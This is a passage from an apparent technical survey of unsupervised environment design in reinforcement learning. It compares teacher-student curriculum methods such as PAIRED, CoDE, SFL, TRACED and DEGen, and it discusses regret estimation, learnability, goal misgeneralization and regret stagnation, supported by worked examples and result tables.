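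Suppose R is −0.5 and the teacher skips with probability 0.1. A single step contributes −0.5 × log 0.1, or about 1.15, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces this to about 0.35, so the teacher learns to skip more often and the site becomes simpler. If R is +0.5, the signs reverse, and the teacher reduces the loss by adding more elements.

In these experiments, 26 of the 40 kinds of element required the student to enter or select information, and the others were mostly distractions. As training continued, the teacher made sites with fewer pages but more elements per page, and a growing share of those elements belonged to the task.

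Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, identified another problem with PAIRED, which would arise even if the teacher knew the true regret. Without a bonus for speed, the teacher has no incentive to start with easy levels. If every level is also solvable, the best possible return is the same on all of them, so regret is highest on the levels the student is most likely to fail.

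For example, a student that gets each step of a task right with probability 0.9 completes a 10-step task about 35% of the time and a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. A teacher rewarded for true regret would keep adding steps, as a minimax adversary would. A real antagonist would fail the long tasks too, so the estimated regret would drop to zero.

The 2022 method, Compositional Design of Environments (CoDE), therefore rewards the teacher directly for suitable difficulty. If the best student's return is above an upper threshold, the teacher receives N/N_max, where N is the number of elements it used and N_max is the most it could have used. If the return is below a lower threshold, the teacher loses the same amount. A site with 6 of 10 possible elements gives the teacher 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. CoDE combines this reward with an estimate of regret like the one in Flexible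 PAIRED.

Gur and colleagues trained CoDE with two students, the same number as PAIRED, and tested both methods on five unseen kinds of website.

| Task | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 20% | 92% |
| Enter an address | 8% | 98% |
| Enter payment details | 16% | 93% |
| Book a flight | 20% | 95% |
| Shop | 6% | 95% |

In a grid world with keys, doors, balls and boxes, CoDE's students solved 45% of tasks, compared with 16% for PAIRED's. Rewards there were so rare that often neither student earned one, which left the regret at zero.

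The difficulty reward accounts for much of the improvement. It was enough on its own for easier tasks such as entering payment details, but the full method did better on harder ones. Performance was lower when the teacher built sites from 3,500 elements taken from 200 real websites, with success on unseen sites ranging from 9% on the hardest payment forms to 63% on some login pages.

CoDE brings back hand-chosen thresholds, which Dennis and colleagues had criticised in POET. It also needs a measure of difficulty that the teacher can control. Counting elements works reasonably well for web forms, but in a maze one badly placed block can affect difficulty more than 20 others. Gur and colleagues add that the budget does not suit open-ended tasks or tasks whose goal the student cannot reach.

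### Keeping the teacher's choices varied

Mediratta and colleagues wanted to keep the trained teacher because replay and editing build each level separately, whereas they hoped a network could recombine what it had learned from many levels. Their simplest fix was an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the quantity that training maximises. A policy loses part of this bonus if it settles on a few choices. They gave the bonus to the teacher and both students.

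The next table compares it with their second repair, in which the students imitate each other. The racing figures are mean returns on the same 20 circuits for ten students per method. The maze figures are average success rates on 12 unseen mazes for five students per method.

| Method | Racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
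| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 64% | – |
| ACCEL | – | – | 61% |

The racing averages for PAIRED and robust PLR differ slightly from those of Jiang and colleagues, although the results for each circuit are the same.

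The bonus alone raised PAIRED's racing average from 26 to 498, and the tracks became much more complex. This suggests that an ordinary training setting caused much of the car-racing collapse. Jiang and colleagues had used no bonus for PAIRED in this game, and the only other coefficient they had tried for the teacher was 0.01. Mediratta and colleagues tried values up to 0.2 and chose 0.1.

In the mazes, the bonus roughly doubled PAIRED's success rate. With 0 to 60 blocks, PAIRED with the bonus reached 52%, but the standard error of 13 percentage points is too large to tell whether it still falls short of ACCEL's 61%. The comparison is also uneven because the PAIRED variants trained for about 250 million steps, while ACCEL trained for about 400 million but with fewer policy updates.

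Mediratta and colleagues also chose their settings partly by performance on 3 of the 20 circuits and 3 of the 12 mazes that later counted in the final scores. Jiang and colleagues had tuned their methods on the same three circuits, but Mediratta and colleagues tried many more settings for the PAIRED variants. This wider search may have slightly favoured those variants.

### Letting the students imitate each other

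In the racing game, the protagonist was failing on tracks that the antagonist had already learned to drive, so the antagonist could serve as a demonstrator. OpenAI researchers had used a similar idea in asymmetric self-play, where one student learned from the other's solution to a task.

Mediratta and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the protagonist's action probabilities move away from the antagonist's. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

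D = Σ π_A(a) log( π_A(a) / π_P(a) )

where π_A(a) and π_P(a) are the probabilities that the antagonist and the protagonist give to action a in the same situation. If there are two actions and the antagonist chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a protagonist that chooses evenly has a penalty of about 0.37. The penalty is zero if its probabilities match the antagonist's. The protagonist still learns from its own returns, and the penalty applies only every few updates. In two-way imitation, the antagonist also has a penalty for differing from the protagonist.

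Imitation has a drawback, because PAIRED's teacher depends on differences between the students. Suppose each success in a maze earns 1 and a perfect student would always succeed. The antagonist succeeds 80% of the time and the protagonist 20%, so the estimated regret is 0.6 and the true regret is 0.8. After some imitation, the success rates are 75% and 65%. The estimate has fallen to 0.1, but the true regret is still 0.35. If the students became identical, their average returns would be equal on every level, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer one level over another.

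Another risk of two-way imitation is that the antagonist copies a weaker student. This would lower the standard against which PAIRED measures regret, possibly on levels the antagonist had already mastered.

Imitation helped in some tests and appeared to hurt in others. In the racing game, the bonus with two-way imitation gave the best average, 641, about 110 points above robust PLR, with standard errors of about 7 on each. Adding one-way imitation to the bonus lowered the average from 498 to 386. In the 25-block mazes, one-way imitation helped when combined with the bonus, but neither kind helped without it. In mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, two-way imitation alone cut PAIRED's success rate from 21% to 11%, and the bonus did best without any imitation.

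Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist did not need to copy the protagonist in the 25-block mazes because both were already doing equally well. They acknowledge that imitation can make a student less robust on unfamiliar levels where falling behind isn't the main problem, but they did not separately test how much of this loss of robustness comes from the shrinking regret estimate. A designer would also struggle to predict which kind of imitation to use, since a different kind worked best in each of the three settings.

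### Replacing the trained teacher with an editor

For the last fix, Mediratta and colleagues replaced the trained teacher with ACCEL's random level editor, which cannot undergo entropy collapse because it doesn't learn. They kept PAIRED's two students and scored each level by the gap between the students' returns.

In mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, this version succeeded in 50% of attempts, about the same as a trained teacher with an entropy bonus. A variant with Flexible PAIRED's regret estimate reached 36%. ACCEL scored 61% with the same kind of editor. Based on this result, Mediratta and colleagues suggested that ACCEL's positive value loss selects better levels than the gap between two students. On obstacle courses for the two-legged walker, the version with the editor again did better than PAIRED and worse than ACCEL.

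ACCEL's 61% is far below the 90% that Parker-Holder and colleagues reported in 2022. One reason may be that they ran several test episodes in parallel, which tends to include too many short ones. A student that reaches the goal finishes sooner than one that fails, so this can inflate the success rate. Mediratta and colleagues ran the episodes one after another to avoid this bias.

They also combined the repairs in a small experiment, with ten students per method and no further tuning. The editor with one-way imitation solved the test mazes in 79% of attempts, compared with 75% for ACCEL. Adding the entropy bonus lowered the editor's success rate to 61%. This setup had no trained teacher to benefit from the bonus, so the bonus could only make the students' actions more random.

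PAIRED's best maze result therefore came from a version that no longer had a trained teacher. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compared PAIRED with a trained teacher to training on random levels in a standard grid maze, and the results were still very close.

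## 2021 to 2026: Regret scores that favour the wrong levels

Replay and random editing don't need a trained teacher, but they still need a score to decide which levels the student practises. Most of these methods use positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021 as estimates of regret. Both scores rank sealed mazes at or near the bottom, but they can also give near-top ranks to levels the student has already mastered.

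### Where the estimates go wrong

In one example maze, the route takes 25 steps and the best possible return is 0.91, so a student that has never reached the goal has a regret of 0.91. If the student predicts a return of 0.2 at every step, its maximum Monte Carlo score is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, because its highest return so far is 0. With γ = λ = 1, its positive value loss is 0, because it never does better than it predicted. If the student predicts 0 throughout, both scores are 0.

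A sealed maze that looks the same to the student gets the same two scores, so neither score can distinguish a maze that nobody can solve from one that this student cannot solve yet. With λ below 1, positive value loss can be slightly above zero if the student's predictions rise before it fails, but this can also happen in a sealed maze.

PAIRED's estimate can be positive even when the two students are equally good, because it subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best one. Suppose the students are identical and each makes N = 4 attempts, with a 0.5 chance of success on each. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the expected estimate is 0.9375 − 0.5 = 0.4375.

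In an ordinary maze this is close to the true regret, which is 0.5 because a perfect student would always succeed. But if the only door to the goal opens at random in half of all episodes, no policy can succeed more than half the time. The true regret is then zero, yet the teacher still earns 0.4375 on average. That reward never falls, because the students have nothing left to learn.

A simpler score uses only the student's success rate p. If every success earns 1 and some policy always succeeds, regret is exactly 1 − p. The table compares this with learnability, p(1 − p).

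| Success rate p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

On an unsolvable level, 1 − p is 1, its maximum, while the true regret is 0, so a teacher that maximises 1 − p is again a minimax adversary. Learnability is 0 on unsolvable levels, but it is no higher for a level the student solves 10% of the time than for one the student solves 90% of the time.

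### Buffers full of mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how well the two standard scores find useful levels. Their main environment was JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot crosses an 11 by 11 metre map. The robot detects obstacles with a laser scanner that reaches 6 metres, knows the direction of its goal, and chooses its speed and turning rate. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision.

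The paper took the best student trained by prioritized level replay (PLR) with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 random maps on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered maps also scored highly. These correlations come from a single student and are weaker than the paper's main claim, that the scores follow success rate rather than regret, would suggest.

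Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's predictions cause the problem. A robot that sees only part of the map has trouble predicting its return, and both scores depend on those predictions. A simplified calculation supports this explanation. In it, a success earns a reward of 1, γ = λ = 1, and the student's prediction stays the same throughout an episode. An accurate student predicts its true success rate p on each level, while one that cannot tell levels apart predicts 0.7 on all of them.

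| Success rate p | Positive value loss, accurate student | Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate student | Positive value loss, always predicts 0.7 | Maximum Monte Carlo, always predicts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the student's value predictions are accurate, positive value loss equals learnability, and maximum Monte Carlo equals true regret on every level the student has solved at least once. When the student instead predicts the same value for every level, maximum Monte Carlo gives the same score to every level it has solved, and positive value loss rises steadily with the success rate. Positive value loss is highest on mastered levels because the student's return exceeds its prediction every time.

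Rutherford and colleagues also looked at the levels in each method's buffer. The table gives averages over all of training and three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
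| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Selected for learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The figures for random levels imply that the student almost always solved about seven in ten of them and almost never solved the rest. Selecting levels by regret score excluded many of the levels the student failed, which raised the mean success rate, but replaced them with levels it had mastered rather than levels it solved some of the time. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows which levels the methods stored during training.

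### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues then built a method that selects levels by p(1 − p), which they named Sampling For Learnability (SFL). It repeats four steps, shown here with the settings for JaxNav:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without learning, and calculate its success rate.
3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
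4. Train the student on levels drawn from this set for 50 updates, then discard the set and start again.

In Minigrid, the standard grid maze, half the training levels come from the selected set and half are new random ones.

The formula, p(1 − p), comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 for choosing among a fixed pool of tasks. The first factor, p, is the chance that the student succeeds on an attempt and can learn from that success, and 1 − p is how much the student could still improve. They showed that, in two simple learning problems, choosing the task with the highest product gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

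### Testing students on their worst levels

Earlier studies mostly used a few hand-designed test mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are arbitrary and do not test the main claim of regret-based methods, which is that the student copes with its worst solvable levels. Their alternative measures the conditional value at risk (CVaR) in four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure that all of them are solvable.
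2. Run the student ten times on each.
3. Find the α% of levels on which it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report its average success rate.

The second run in step 4 matters because some levels rank among the worst by bad luck, and reusing the first results would make the student look weaker than it is. Each student is scored on its own worst levels, so two methods with the same average score can differ widely at α = 1%.

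In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but students trained with SFL did better on their worst levels over a wide range of α. With four robots, SFL's students beat those of PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization, and the regret-based methods did not improve on domain randomization. In Minigrid, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better on the worst-case levels. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomization in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with 3 million tasks that differ in their goals and in the rules for how objects interact.

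The comparison was fair in most respects. Tuning took 60 training runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. For single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates to compensate for its extra simulation. They did not do this with four robots, where an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run 18. SFL's advantage there may come partly from extra computation.

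To find out whether the poor results came from regret itself or from the estimates of it, "No Regrets" also tested an oracle in single-robot JaxNav. The oracle used SFL's procedure but scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It drew only solvable levels, which makes 1 − p close to true regret. It was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst-case levels and the hand-designed ones. When it could draw from all random levels, it performed poorly because it chose unsolvable ones. The score therefore works only if the unsolvable levels have already been removed, and in most environments solvability is harder to check.

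Further experiments swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss. The choice of score therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the training loop.

Much of the improvement comes from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves, and the exact shape of the score matters less. A variant that treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat every regret-based method in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Another variant approximated true regret by favouring rarely solved levels and giving never-solved ones zero. It matched p(1 − p) in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

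### What learnability gives up

A teacher rewarded for learnability no longer plays a zero-sum game with the student. If the student raises its success rate on a level from 0.1 to 0.5, the teacher's reward rises too, from 0.09 to 0.25. Their interests conflict only when the success rate is above 0.5. The proof that an equilibrium gives a minimax regret policy does not apply to such a game.

Losing the guarantee affects which levels are chosen. Suppose a student solves one level half the time and another only 2% of the time, while a perfect student would always solve both. The student's regret is 0.5 on the first level and 0.98 on the second. Its learnability scores are 0.25 and about 0.02, so SFL trains on the first. As long as the generator supplies enough levels of medium difficulty, the student may never practise the second.

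Estimating success rates also takes a lot of simulation. In JaxNav, each selection round uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In Minigrid, selection uses 50 million steps and training uses about 6.6 million. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run thousands of levels in parallel on one graphics processor. In Minigrid, selection took 2.2 seconds and training took 35 seconds. With a slow simulator or a real robot, selection would take up most of the time.

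Even repeated attempts can fail to identify levels that are hard but solvable. A student that succeeds 5% of the time fails eight attempts in a row with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The estimated learnability is then zero, just as it is for a sealed maze. The older regret scores can miss such levels too.

Finally, the formula p(1 − p) works only when outcomes are either success or failure. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance of the return could replace it when outcomes are a matter of degree. They also limit their method to environments without chance events. The maze with the randomly opening door, for example, could keep the maximum learnability of 0.25 for the rest of training.

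### A teacher that provably settles

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* takes up that suggestion and also asks when a regret-based teacher and its student stop changing. The 2025 method, called NCC after the nonconvex-concave problem it solves, simplifies the teacher enough for a proof that training settles. The teacher does not build anything. It holds a list of levels with a probability yᵢ for each, and adjusts those probabilities to maximise

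Σ yᵢ sᵢ + αH(y)

where sᵢ is the student's score on level i, H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, and α sets how strongly the teacher spreads its choices.

For a fixed student, this objective has a single optimum, where yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), ignoring a small minimum probability that the proof requires. With α = 0.05, a level with a regret of 0.36 would come up about 2.7 times as often as one with a regret of 0.31. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all its weight on the highest-scoring level.

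The proof also requires a fixed list of levels and a teacher that learns much faster than the student. Under these conditions, training at some point reaches a policy that small changes can hardly improve, even when the teacher responds as well as it can. The bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε measures how much improvement remains possible, so halving ε may take 16 times as many updates. The result is only local, so a very different policy might have a much smaller worst-case regret.

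The proof covers any score that makes the game zero-sum, including regret and the negative of the student's return. A minimax adversary therefore has the same convergence guarantee, but it would still favour sealed mazes if the list contained any, so training can converge even when the levels are not worth training on. The proof does not cover learnability, because that score does not make the game zero-sum.

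The researchers generalised learnability to environments with graded outcomes. They run the student several times on a level, take the standard deviation of its returns, and multiply it by a weight from a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels in the list. A level whose average return is two standard deviations from the centre gets about 14% of the weight of one at the centre. The researchers added the curve because, in several environments, returns also varied widely on levels where the student did very badly.

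The versions the researchers tested use proximal policy optimisation instead of the simpler learning rule in the proof, often replace low-scoring levels with new ones, and sometimes use learnability. The researchers departed from the theory in these ways because the version that follows it performed worse. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover the experimental results.

They trained ten students per method in three environments. In Minigrid, where the true regret can be calculated, NCC with regret did far better than any other method on the worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where regret has to be estimated, NCC clearly improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability. An NCC run there took about 3.5 hours, compared with 9.3 for SFL and 2.8 for PLR. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, NCC with generalised learnability beat PLR with maximum Monte Carlo, the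 best earlier method, but did about as well as SFL with the same generalised score.

These results agree with those from the JaxNav oracle. True regret is a good guide when researchers can calculate it, but when they can only estimate it, learnability tends to be a better guide than the usual estimates. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rutherford and Beukman worked on both.

### Adding the student's errors about the world

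Other researchers kept regret as the goal and tried to estimate it better. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from the observation that positive value loss reflects only errors in the student's predicted returns. A student may also do badly because it does not know what its actions will lead to. They train an additional network to predict the next observation from the current one and the student's action, and estimate regret as

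positive value loss + α × average prediction error

This could help with solvable levels that the student has never finished. Their positive value loss is near zero, but anything unfamiliar in them raises their score. It also raises the score of sealed mazes, which weakens the protection against unsolvable levels. Prediction error also stays high where the outcome is partly random.

TRACED adds a second quantity, co-learnability, which estimates whether training on one level helps with others. Suppose the student trains on level A and then replays B and C, whose estimated regrets have fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 and from 0.30 to 0.28. The co-learnability of A is the average drop, 0.06. Calculating this average takes little compute, but B and C may have become easier because of other levels the student played at the same time. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that co-learnability is only a rough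 substitute for measuring each level's own contribution.

The method otherwise follows ACCEL's loop of replaying and editing levels, and ranks levels by estimated regret plus a multiple of co-learnability. The next table shows what each addition contributed after 10,000 updates, with five students per version. The maze figures are average success rates on 12 unseen mazes, and the walker figures are average returns on six obstacle courses. Standard errors are in brackets.

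| Version | Mazes | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | – | 50 (11) |
| TRACED without prediction error | 60% (10) | 62 (11) |
| TRACED without co-learnability | 50% (9) | 78 (18) |
| Full TRACED | 70% (4) | 90 (13) |

The full method has the highest average in both environments, but most of the differences between its versions could be due to chance. When Cho and colleagues multiplied the weight of the prediction error by 100, success in the mazes fell to 7%, as one would expect if unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to choose a level.

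In the main maze comparison, TRACED's average success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's after the same number of updates, though it took 6% more time. TRACED with 10,000 updates also matched or beat ACCEL with 20,000, in about half the training time. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, TRACED solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% after 20,000, but results varied too much between students to rank the two.

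TRACED's levels also became harder sooner than ACCEL's. After 10,000 updates, 15% of the obstacle courses in TRACED's buffer exceeded at least two difficulty thresholds, such as a maximum gap width. ACCEL's buffer had no such courses even after 20,000 updates.

Cho and colleagues ran fewer parallel simulations than the original ACCEL experiments did, which may have lowered the baselines' scores, although they argue that the comparison is still fair. They also left SFL out of the maze and walker experiments, so those experiments do not show whether a better regret estimate beats learnability.

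### Counting results below expectation

Positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the student does better than it predicted, but on hard levels the student usually does worse than it predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reverses the comparison with a score called maximised negative advantage (MNA). At each step, MNA takes the highest return the student came to expect from that point on, counting rewards already received, and subtracts the return it actually got. It averages these gaps over the episode, and a setting λ blends calculations that look different numbers of steps ahead.

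The three-step episode used earlier to compare regret scores shows the difference. The student predicts returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Setting λ = 1 means looking ahead to the end of the episode.

| Outcome | Positive value loss | MNA |
|---|---|---|
| Student succeeds and earns 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| Student fails, having solved the maze before | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the student at one point expected 0.9 and received nothing, so MNA is 0.9. A sealed maze would also score 0.9 if the student expected as much from it. The researchers therefore set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but it also means the score again misses solvable levels that the student can't solve yet.

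They first tested the older scores by training a generator to maximise positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo. The students did no better than with domain randomization, and generally did worse. A flawed score can do more damage here than in replay, because a replay method can choose only among the levels a random generator supplies, while a trained generator can keep changing its designs to raise the score.

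Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) builds a maze while the student explores it. Whenever unfinished tiles come into the student's 5 by 5 view, the generator fills them with walls, empty floor or objects before the student moves on. Its reward for each decision is the part of the score that comes from the steps between that decision and the next. The generator can therefore learn which choices mattered more easily than PAIRED's, which receives a single reward per maze.

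The researchers tested the methods in standard mazes, in mazes where the student has to fetch a key to unlock a door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked tiles. The training mazes were 13 × 13 tiles. The table gives each method's average success rate on unseen test levels across eight students, with standard errors of 5 percentage points or less.

| Method and score | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
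|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, selecting levels with a bad score was much worse than not selecting them at all. Few random mazes require the key, because the student can usually walk around the door. Students trained using PLR with positive value loss solved only 3% of the test mazes, while those trained on unselected random mazes solved 52%. PAIRED also did extremely poorly, probably because its antagonist had not learned to use the key either.

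In the key mazes, SFL did better than random selection but much worse than MNA. The researchers suggest that an episode's final outcome contains too little information when only a small group of levels requires a new skill. MNA uses the student's predictions throughout the episode, so it can identify a level where the student predicted it would reach the goal but then could not.

Some trained generators still work poorly with a better score. When a generator built each maze in full before the student entered, students trained with MNA solved only 34% of standard mazes and 8% of key mazes. DEGen's advantage over replay grew with maze size. After training on key mazes of 17 × 17 tiles, DEGen's students solved 78% of the test mazes, and students trained by PLR with MNA solved 77%. After training on mazes of 21 × 21 tiles, the figures were 80% and 43%.

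Each method received the same number of student updates in these comparisons, but a DEGen run took almost 26 hours and a PLR run about 7. PLR could therefore have made nearly four times as many updates in the time DEGen took.

The ranking partly reverses in Sokoban. With ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo reached 51% and MNA only 21%, while with PLR the two scores tied. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. The researchers suspect that a score favouring difficulty helps less when most solvable levels are difficult anyway. A student early in training needs the few easy puzzles, and maximum Monte Carlo's preference for levels with a high success rate may help it find them.

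## 2022 to 2025: What exact minimax regret guarantees, and where it stalls

Better regret estimates matter only if a teacher that knew the true regret would train a good student. Such a teacher can keep a student from learning the wrong goal. But when the student cannot see everything relevant, the teacher may keep showing it levels on which the student has nothing left to learn.

### A student that pursues the wrong goal

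A student can navigate well and still pursue a goal its designer did not intend. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Running to the corner earns almost as much reward as looking for the cheese, so the mouse may learn to run there even when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels but not on others.

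Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked which training objectives rule out such a student. They call a level distinguishing if a student could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than some amount C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

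Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one such policy pursues the proxy goal on every level. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If a share β of the levels after training is distinguishing, this policy loses more than βC on average.

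With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 during training and more than 0.5 afterwards. The theorem shows that this policy satisfies the training objective, but not that training will find it.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the student can see the whole level, a single policy can play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of levels. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original mix, because a teacher that maximises regret will choose them. If the teacher falls short of the highest regret by δ, the bound becomes ε + δ.

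Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. This holds whatever training method finds the policy.

The guarantee assumes that the teacher can build distinguishing levels and that the reward on them reflects the true goal. If the designer's reward function also rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner, minimizing regret will not correct the mistake. A minimax adversary offers no comparable protection if it can build sealed mazes, because a student that ignores the cheese does no worse in them than any other student.

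### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds with mazes of 13 × 13 tiles. The student saw the whole maze, as the second theorem requires. For each world they built one generator of mostly distinguishing levels and one of other levels, and mixed the two. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the students on distinguishing levels only.

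| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, each chest takes one key to open. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a student that has learned to value keys makes long detours to collect keys it can't use.

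When the share of distinguishing levels was below that in the table, students trained by domain randomization still performed well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, which edits high-regret levels, usually succeeded at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, both succeeded when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. In most cases they trained on these levels much more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

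The regret methods took nearly twice as long to train because they also had to play levels to score them. Training domain randomization for much longer made it only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, so extra computation probably does not explain the difference.

The results depended heavily on how regret was estimated. One estimate subtracted the student's recent average return from its highest return so far on the level, much like maximum Monte Carlo. The other used the true best return, calculated from the map. With the true value, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Robust PLR with the first estimate was the least reliable of the regret methods.

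The first of two main causes of failure was that both methods depended on the generator to supply distinguishing levels. The edits in ACCEL's main version could move walls but not the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL sometimes prevented misgeneralization even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

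The second was bad estimation. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. A student rarely opens all three chests quickly by chance, so the highest recorded return is well below the best possible, and the level appears to have little regret. ACCEL then edits levels that the estimate wrongly favours. Calculating the true value here meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each maze, which would be impractical in a larger environment.

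### Regret that no student can remove

The student in these experiments could see the whole level, but in most environments in this field it cannot. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that when the student cannot see the whole level, a teacher with perfect knowledge of regret can halt the student's learning.

The paper's example uses two T-shaped mazes, in which the student walks up a corridor and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the student cannot tell from its observations which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. The teacher can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

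Suppose the student turns left with probability q. If the goal is on the left, its average return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A policy that always turns left would earn 1 there, so the student's regret is 2(1 − q). If the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The larger regret is smallest at q = ½, where both equal 1, because favoring either direction raises the regret in one of the two mazes. This is irreducible regret, which no policy can remove from all the levels at once.

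Regret in an ordinary maze never exceeds 0.9, even if the student always fails. The teacher therefore gets a higher reward from the T-mazes, and at equilibrium it shows each of them half the time and never shows an ordinary maze. The student has nothing left to learn in the T-mazes and cannot practise anything else. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

| Student | Regret in each T-maze | Regret in ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
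|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, fails every ordinary maze | 1.0 | Up to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, plays every ordinary maze perfectly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

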